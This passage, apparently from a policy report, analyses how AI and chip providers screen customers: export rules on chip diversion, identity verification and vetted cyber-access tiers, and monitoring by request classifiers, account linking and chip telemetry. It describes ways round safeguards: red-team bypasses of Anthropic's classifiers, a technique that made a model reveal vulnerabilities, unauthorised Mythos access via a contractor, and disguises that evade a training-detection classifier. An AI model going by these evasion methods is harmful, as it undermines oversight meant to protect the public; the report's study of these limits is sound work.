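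The licence duty still attaches to the chips, although one news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than the threshold to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after it already has the chips.

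Data centres that were supplying this much before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters more to a provider that plans to keep buying American chips than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule applies only to sellers who "know", which in export law includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the rule by refusing to ask. But a seller who asked sensible questions and was told convincing lies may not have broken it, whereas the Treasury's 50 percent rule makes no such allowance.

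The second part of the rule applies according to where the chips are going, regardless of what the seller knows about the customer's owners. Commerce now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale.

Because the duty applies to exported chips, it does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the Commerce Department control remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's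 *BIS Export Policy Shift*. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

### Chips that reached Chinese companies anyway

The year of uncertainty before the May guidance gave Chinese companies an opportunity to acquire restricted chips. Quartz (2026) reported concern that some with operations in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through their subsidiaries without the required licences. How many chips were acquired this way is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not recover these chips, and it let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the ones they had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance did not define "bona fide".

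Other companies have used an intermediary. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A supplier that checked Speedmatrix's name against the Pentagon's list would presumably have found no match, although Alibaba is on it. Even if the supplier had visited the data centre and found every chip in place, the inspection wouldn't have shown who was connected to them.

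US agencies have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, since 2024, and Singapore and Malaysia are examining whether chips or servers were rerouted through data centres in the region, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. An investigation is not proof of wrongdoing. If three governments need this long to trace a company's chips, though, a supplier's sales staff are unlikely to be able to work out where chips will end up before they close a deal.

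In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. In both cases the problem was what would happen after the sale, which a check on the buyer's name could not reveal. These prosecutions, like the AI companies' threat reports, cover only people who were caught.

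The main recent estimate of the total comes from Nanos and colleagues, who say that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for between 750,000 and a million chips.

The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Such mismatches are normal because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The gap therefore measures indirect trade, some of which is legal, since the customs category includes ordinary servers.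 Nanos and colleagues argue that many of these machines must be AI servers because the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit. They put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

These statistics support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. At eight chips per server, that is 220,000 chips, which would draw between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts. The remainder would have to come from earlier years, other routes, or private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which do not show up in the Taiwanese gap. They give no range for the total. Their work is good evidence that diversion runs to billions of dollars a year, but much weaker evidence for any exact number of chips.

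Screening renters is less useful when there is a large supply of diverted chips, because a laboratory that a Malaysian data centre turns away can rent the same hardware from somebody in China at a higher price. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### What Chinese companies rent abroad

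No one seems to have published a total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that The Wall Street Journal described giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, reports that Moonshot, one of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation, rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers.

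After the November rule, customers or providers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. At $7.19 an hour per chip, that sum would rent about 200,000 B300 chips for a year. The real number could be quite different, because the contracts may run for several years and long contracts are usually cheaper, but it is still far more than a provider could have mistaken for small business.

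Much of this renting was legal, and even a listing did not necessarily prevent it. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, a Chinese laboratory also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Yet a source told Reuters that the November rule could delay the company's next flagship model until early 2027 or later, which suggests that Z.AI was still counting on renting American chips. Matching the name correctly would not have blocked such rentals, or the purchases that Singapore subsidiaries made from OpenAI and Google.

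Moonshot expects the rule to slow its releases. The company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 months or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. This forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, which the rule may not cause, because Commerce can grant licences and smaller rentals remain legal. The sources are anonymous, and a company negotiating over access might have its own reasons to overstate or understate the damage.

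Z.AI's delay shows how hard it will be to isolate the rule's effect. The company had planned to release its model in November and was already late when the rule arrived. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which are a form of behaviour-based monitoring. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. SemiAnalysis says Chinese laboratories may also move their training to China and use overseas data centres only to run finished models.

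If Moonshot's forecast is right, the rule would be more useful than most of the screening described so far. Moonshot publishes its models for download, so slower releases would give American companies more time before a capability they restrict becomes available to everyone. The rule would do this by covering every large Chinese renter, including the many with no military connection.

### Staying below the threshold

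Customers who know the threshold know how much computing power they can rent without a check. The simplest way to avoid it is to split work between data centres, which the November rule addresses by counting linked data centres together when they share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether Commerce would count them as one. The rule appears to count everything a data centre supplies to companies based in the restricted countries, so several modest Chinese customers could together take one provider over the limit.

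This counting misses a customer that divides its work among unrelated providers, the gap that Egan and Heim hoped to close by having providers share information. Training is harder to divide this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. Running a finished model requires much less data exchange, so a customer can divide that work with little loss. The threshold therefore covers large training runs better than the everyday use of models.

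A lower threshold would not necessarily be better. Halving it would cover more evaders, but also more ordinary companies, so the provider would have less time and money to investigate each one. A provider checking 50 large customers can visit them and look at who pays the bills, but with 5,000 it would probably just ask them to fill in an online form.

### Who bears the cost

Even a $50,000 investigation of a customer that spends $12.6 million a year would cost the provider only about 0.4 percent of that revenue. Most of the cost of checking comes from losing the customer afterwards, and some of it falls on companies that were never under suspicion.

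Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. A Thai hospital or a Malaysian bank that wanted the same servers may now have to wait for a licence because data centres in its country have Chinese tenants. Such buyers are false positives of a rule based on location, much like the ordinary programmers whom Anthropic's regional ban excludes.

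The rule has also given American companies a small advantage, since they can buy chips in the five countries without a licence. Other buyers may be able to rent more cheaply for a while. The price of a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, when Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones. The fall is consistent with providers having lost customers, but four weeks of prices are weak evidence.

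Nvidia began its own restrictions before the rule appeared. It reportedly told cloud companies abroad that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes one complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". The quota requires providers to know where their customers are based, useful information that some may never have collected. But it treats all Chinese revenue alike. A provider that earned 60 percent of its income from Chinese game studios would fail, while one that earned 40 percent from a supplier to the Chinese army would pass.

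## Verifying who users are: benefits and costs

Model providers have too many customers to investigate each one the way a compute provider can, but they have begun asking some customers for a passport.

Identity verification moves the burden of proof to the customer, who must produce a document before the provider will open the account or unlock a capability. Vetted access requires more, usually evidence of a job or project that needs the capability. Unlisted strangers, whom a list check would let through, fail vetting unless they provide that evidence.

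The result therefore depends on how hard it is for a dangerous person to produce the evidence, and no longer on list coverage, which limited screening most in the earlier examples. A passport alone is easy to produce, since most lone offenders have one. Proof of two years' work as a security tester is much harder to produce, but many honest people don't have it either.

Suppose 10,000 people want an AI model's help with advanced hacking techniques and 100 of them are dangerous. With the earlier illustrative figures, list-based screening stops 12 of the 100. A provider that requires professional evidence might stop 90, who either can't supply it or don't try, but it might also lose 2,500 of the 9,900 honest applicants. That is about 32 honest people lost for each additional dangerous person stopped. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on what evidence the provider asks for.

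### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, is the largest vetting programme with published rules. It began in early 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the company as shifting from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red.

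Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix has closed a security hole. It makes several of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse such requests, but has no effect on the newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Red is for penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and for people who write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. It reduces refusals on the newest models too, and adds models trained for cybersecurity. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced of these specialised models.

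The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, complied with 1.5 percent of them under standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0 percent. An impostor would therefore get almost no extra help with such requests from Blue access, but help with nearly all of them from Red. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so it understates how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

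OpenAI's checks get stricter in roughly the same proportion. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, an applicant must be at least 18, pay for a plan, and turn on a security setting that disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. The applicant must also register a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in. Identity verification begins only after these steps, and OpenAI may still reject the applicant afterwards. It considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

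A passport check doesn't stop a thief from using a verified account with a stolen password. With a hardware key, the thief would also need the key itself, because the secret on a qualifying key can't be copied. The key also makes casual sharing harder, but the owner can still sign in on somebody else's computer.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate review for organisations. The company fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking firm, contacts it for a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then checks the company's eligibility and suitability itself. Red customers must route all logins through their company's central sign-on system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses approved in advance. The company's own administrators decide which employees get access, so OpenAI largely relies on the company to vet its staff.

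Several safeguards remain after a customer is approved. The extra permissions are off by default, the models still refuse some requests, and customers may not resell access or build it into their own products. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. This rule is hard to enforce through vetting, because permission applies only to a particular job, and a professional penetration tester who passes vetting can still attack a network without permission.

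OpenAI can't approve applicants in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, however good their evidence. Its support staff also can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, which is the kind of refusal without appeal that RUSI objected to.

According to the same help page, OpenAI "corrected a technical issue" in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited their owners to verify again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. The fault may have let people into the programme without a proper check, or it may only have damaged the records of people who had passed, in which case OpenAI cut off legitimate defenders because of its own mistake.

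OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of people across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many applicants it rejected, why it rejected them, or how many approved users later misused their access. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can estimate what share of dangerous applicants the checks stop. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says only that the measures reduce the risk but "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

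### Anthropic's selected organisations

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing programme gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, seemed to have this approach in mind when he told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as Axios reported.

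The two companies' policies have since converged. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* presents limiting access to a small group at first as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before criminals got similar models. In October, Anthropic opened newer Mythos models to a wider range of applicants, including individuals, under three tiers. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two.

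| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
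| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is unusually specific about the evidence it accepts. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. It reviews each organisation for the top tier together with the US government.

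Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons why an organisation might not get access. One is the legal environment it works in, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Another is its customers. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies, whereas OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among those it has approved. A police contractor that OpenAI trusts could therefore be a doubtful case for Anthropic.

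Neither version of the page gives the number of applicants, approvals or rejections. The only clue to demand is a notice that reviews for the middle tier are taking longer than the two-week target.

Anthropic also checks some ordinary users. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes prompts that may appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or when the company runs what it calls routine integrity checks. The customer photographs a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie, which Persona compares with the document. Persona, not Anthropic, stores the images, but Anthropic can look at the records when it reviews an appeal. The process establishes who the customer is but not what they want to do, so it is identity verification rather than vetted access.

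### The nationality order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a government order to bar all foreign nationals from both, without details of the security concern. Anthropic shut Fable down for everyone less than five hours later. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, which got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59.

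The government's concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

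On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company on Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The fix that accompanied the end of the order restricted what users could make the model do and required no information about their nationality.

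Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Ball pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China while barring Britons from an American model. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

The order depended on users' citizenship, which Anthropic had never needed to record. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address, and the internet address suggests where the customer is. But location would misclassify both a French engineer in California and an American on holiday in Paris. About 7 percent of people living in the United States are not citizens, so a filter that admitted only connections from the United States would have broken the order for roughly one in every 14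 users, even if it had judged every location correctly.

Ordinary identity verification wouldn't have solved the problem either. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which American states issue to many residents who are not citizens. A customer could have passed the company's check with a genuine document without revealing their nationality.

Business customers made compliance harder still, because many people reach a model through another company's product. Anthropic then knows which company pays but seldom who typed the request. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order might cover foreign employees whose software sent requests to Fable automatically, as well as people who logged in themselves. Somebody would have had to check the nationality of every user at every business customer and block the software of any customer that couldn't check its own users.

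A list-based rule would have been much easier to obey at short notice. If the government had sent 500 names, Anthropic could have searched its accounts for them that evening, though it would probably have missed many. A nationality rule covers every foreign user, so Anthropic had to ask all its users their nationality or shut them all out. It might have asked them if it had been given a month's notice, but it was given no notice.

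Mythos 5 came back for some customers four days before the order ended, probably because it had so few customers that officials could approve them as organisations. Vetting customers in advance therefore has some value as preparation for a sudden rule. But to prepare in the same way for the general public, a provider would have to collect the citizenship of hundreds of millions of people for a rule that may never return. Gizmodo described speculation among some users that Anthropic could use its new identity checks to satisfy the government by admitting only people who proved American citizenship.

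### What the checks cost honest users

Automated checks are cheap. The payments company Stripe has listed a document-and-selfie check at $1.50, so checking 10 million customers would cost $15 million. A provider would easily recover the fee from a subscriber who pays $20 a month, but might never recover it from a free user. Vetting costs more because people have to read the evidence, and neither company publishes what it spends.

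The main burden on applicants is the wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. An organisation that wants Red Team Access waits two weeks or longer, and must first attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on its outgoing network traffic. A bank's security department probably has these already, but a three-person testing firm may have to buy or build them before it can apply.

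Some people cannot supply an acceptable identity document. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, but most of them are unlikely to be customers for advanced AI. The more relevant group is people who have documents that a provider won't accept. Anthropic refuses expired documents, temporary paper ones and digital driving licences, which would exclude a refugee with provisional papers or someone waiting for a replacement passport.

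Vetting shuts out a different group, defenders who don't work for established companies. Neither company currently accepts applications from individuals for its offensive tiers, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Independent researchers find many software flaws, but they will get more refusals than employees of a large firm doing the same work. A new testing company may have to wait until its registration is a year old, even if its founders have decades of experience. Criminals don't apply for accreditation and may prefer a downloadable model, so these delays can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

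Identity checks also reject people with valid documents. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people. One of the better systems performed similarly across demographic groups but wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

These rates are much worse than the accuracy figures usually quoted for face recognition. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithms wrongly reject well under 1 percent of pairs of good photographs of the same person, when set to accept about one random impostor in a million. But a customer at home has to complete the whole procedure, with a worn driving licence, poor lighting and a cheap camera, and can fail at any step. The quality of the algorithm also matters.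 NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others, so an impostor's chance of passing may depend on which group the owner of the stolen document belongs to.

With a 10.5 percent error rate, the earlier provider with 10 million customers would wrongly stop about a million people at the first attempt. Anthropic lets users try several times and says that a better photograph or another document resolves most failures. If each retry cleared half of the honest customers still locked out, about 260,000 would remain locked out after two retries, compared with the 10,000 customers flagged by the list check in the earlier example. Retries also help forgers, who can learn something about what the software rejects from each failed attempt.

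That study measured mistakes about genuine people. The share of forged documents that get through is harder to measure, because someone who passes with a forgery looks like any other customer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither error rate for their own checks.

Verification also takes away users' anonymity. Someone who asks a chatbot about an abortion, a debt or an abusive husband may not want a verified name attached to the conversation. Neither company promises that investigators will never see it, and Anthropic says it will disclose verification data where the law requires. Security firms face a related problem with their clients' secrets, because Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, which may include details of unrepaired flaws.

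Stored identity documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who had compromised a customer-service contractor might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Keeping the images at a specialist, as Anthropic does with Persona, may protect them better than a support desk would. But Persona's clients also include OpenAI, Reddit and LinkedIn, so a single breach could affect the customers of many companies. A leak at one provider also weakens verification elsewhere, because stolen documents can be used to pass other companies' identity checks.

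### Accounts that change hands

A criminal can avoid a verification check by renting or buying an account that has already passed. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes sellers who offer bank accounts that have passed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, along with the login, the linked email address and the documents used to open them. The research came from Resistant AI, which sells fraud detection and so benefits from alarm about the subject. Criminals have the same reason to steal or fake AI accounts. Okta, which also sells protection against such attacks, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that attackers used throwaway email addresses to create very large numbers of false identities for AI services.

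Compulsory verification would still hinder the largest operations more than a lone offender, who needs to buy or borrow only one account. A network like the one behind the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns would need thousands of people willing to show their faces, or thousands of convincing forgeries, and more whenever the provider closed an account.

Mythos Preview was the most carefully vetted release of all, with about 40 organisations chosen by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it regularly. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Each of the chosen organisations has employees and suppliers whom Anthropic did not choose.

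Each extension of access adds people who could pass it on. Suppose each approved person has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With 1,000 approved people, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent. With 10,000, it is 63 percent. Limits on the number of users per organisation, such as Anthropic's 75 and 25, reduce this risk, but they also force a bank with 200 security testers to choose which of them go without access.

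This kind of leak does less damage than theft of the model, because the provider can close the account once it notices. The outsiders reportedly kept their access to Mythos for about two weeks before the press covered it, which was plenty of time to find a software flaw.

### What supporters say in reply

Verification may increase access for people who do dangerous-sounding work for good reasons, such as the security firm in BlueDot Impact's example. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards block many requests that were probably harmless, because it could not tell who was asking. In OpenAI's test, a vetted tester on its Red tier gets help with nearly all the advanced requests, while an ordinary user gets help with almost none. A passport photo and a two-week wait seem reasonable requirements for that much more access.

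This is a good argument for tiers, where only people who want the extra capability have to prove anything. It is a much weaker argument for checking every user of an ordinary chatbot, since those users would give up the same privacy and get nothing new in return.

Supporters also argue that verification helps after misuse, because a provider that knows a customer's real name can tell the police whom to look for and can recognise the same person when he applies again. The anti-money-laundering record supports this, since identity records help banks find the accounts of known suspects. Having to give a real name may deter a lone offender. The effect is weaker for a criminal with a bought account, because the name leads investigators to somebody whose documents he stole, and weaker still for a laboratory in a country that won't extradite its staff. A name is also useful only if somebody notices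 the misuse.

Cryptography can partly answer the privacy objection. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The holder proves their identity once to an issuer, such as a government office, which gives them a signed credential to keep on a phone. When a website asks, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the credential is valid. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so companies can't combine their records. A company can still limit each person to one account and keep a banned user from returning.

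The same technique can prove a single fact, such as being over 18 or holding a particular citizenship. If most of Fable's users had had such a credential in June, Anthropic could have checked only whether they were American and kept the model running for those who were, without storing anyone's passport. Few people have one yet. EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, but Anthropic would not accept them as proof under its current rules, which exclude digital identity documents.

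Credentials of this kind also lose some of the benefits of verification. If the provider never learns the customer's name, it cannot give it to the police unless the issuer keeps a way to reveal it, and then users have to trust the issuer. People can also lend or sell credentials, as they do accounts. The design suits a provider that mainly wants to stop one customer from opening thousands of accounts. It is less suitable when someone asks for help with a pathogen, because it hides the name that the police may need within hours.

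## Monitoring what users do: benefits and costs

An anonymous credential hides a customer's name, but the provider still sees what the customer asks for. In behaviour-based monitoring, the provider assesses customers by their requests, the timing of those requests, their payments and the hardware they use. Because the provider doesn't need to know anything about the person beforehand, monitoring might catch a lone offender who passes both list-based screening and identity verification. But the provider has no behaviour to assess until the customer starts using the service.

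| Form of monitoring | What the provider examines | Harm it detects best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | One request and its answer | Help with weapons or hacking | A harmful task split into innocent pieces |
| Account review | One account's activity over weeks | Slow attacks, scams, stolen logins | A customer with many accounts |
| Cross-account detection | Payments, timing and wording shared by several accounts | Distillation, fraud networks | A lone offender |
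| Workload classification | Power, memory and other readings from rented chips | Undeclared training runs | What the model is for |

Monitoring what users do cannot detect a harm that depends only on who the customer is. When a supplier to the Chinese army asks for help with its payroll software, the request looks like any other company's, so only a check on the customer's identity or ownership could stop it.

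### Judging each request

The best-documented request classifiers are Anthropic's, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes an answer, a "probe" takes numbers that the model has already computed internally, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. The total is a score for how harmful the exchange seems. The system averages the score over recent words, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
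2. If the score passes a threshold, a small language model trained for the purpose reads the request and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two results: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the final score is too high, the system stops the answer.

The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses computations the model has already done. In a one-month trial on real traffic, it passed only about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

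Anthropic's original system, from January 2025, cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in a test that *Exstill* (2026) summarises. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computing power. The new version uses only about 1 percent more computing power.

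Anthropic also had people attack four designs in turn. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if a single attack technique got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious holes found | Holes per million attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
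| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few holes. If the newest design were no better than the one before it, testers would have found 1.7 holes on average in 198,000 attempts, with a nearly 50 percent chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the first design, that chance would still be about 12 percent. Testers of the different designs also faced different questions and different Claude models.

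These rates don't measure the share of dangerous customers that the system stops, because a paid tester keeps trying, whereas a real offender may give up or lose the account. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal techniques for defeating the third design, and Anthropic thinks ruling out such techniques is probably impossible.

OpenAI also runs fast classifiers first and has a slower reasoning model check what they flag. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check after the answer has been sent, to keep responses quick. OpenAI can then close the account, but the user already has the answer.

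OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to measure the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and investigators behind it. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so the figure is hard to interpret without a rate of false refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was also better at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no number. It mentions a "significant compute cost" for another monitor, which watches for misconduct by the model itself whenever Astra uses tools.

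Even a refusal rate of 0.05 percent can affect many customers, because it applies to each request and customers send many requests. If refusals fell at random, a customer who sent 200 requests a month would have a 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent chance of at least one refusal. A provider with 10 million such customers would refuse at least one request from about 950,000 of them every month. It can afford to block these requests automatically, but not to pay employees to review each one.

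### Reviewing accounts and linking them

Reviewers concentrate on accounts that are flagged repeatedly. The provider keeps a record of requests and answers for a fixed period, and software searches it for sequences that are suspicious only when taken together. A customer might ask for a list of a company's staff, then an email in the style of its IT department, then a copy of its login page. A reviewer who sees all three requests can recognise preparations for a scam, and the provider can then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it.

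OpenAI has added a milder response. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of hacking-related requests from that account. If OpenAI's suspicion is wrong, the customer loses some answers but keeps the account. A guilty customer can get ordinary treatment again by opening a new account, unless OpenAI links it to the old one.

To link accounts, a provider looks for ones that share a payment card or internet address, become active at the same times or send nearly identical requests. It then judges the linked accounts as one customer. Anthropic uncovered distillation campaigns partly this way.

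Linking accounts also produces false alerts. Students with the same assignment send similar requests the night before it is due, and colleagues share a company card. A provider can reduce these errors by requiring several kinds of link before it raises an alert, but the students could still be flagged because they may also share a university's internet address.

Anthropic has also built a detector for requests that make Claude write out its reasoning in a form useful for training another model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect distillation, a weaker model answers instead, so the copier gets worse training data. Anthropic tells users whenever this happens. The notices are fair to customers it has misjudged, but a copier can use them to learn which requests escape detection.

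### Telling training from other work on rented chips

Compute providers promise not to look at their customers' code or data, but they can read the instruments built into their own chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings show that a customer is training a model. They took nine readings a second apart, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during about 1,400 jobs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. The jobs trained models, ran finished ones, or did unrelated work such as video processing or cryptocurrency mining.

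The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Training is hard to hide because training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as just processing it. The chip first computes the model's output, as it would in normal use, and then works backwards to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computing as the first step. A customer can spread the extra energy over time or mix the training with other jobs, but can't avoid using it.

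Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier. Over five rounds they invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. When the evader didn't know how it worked, it correctly classified an average of 95.2 percent of disguises that were not in its training data. Against evaders who had studied its internals, it detected between 43 and 87 percent. Its worst result was for a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of a model.

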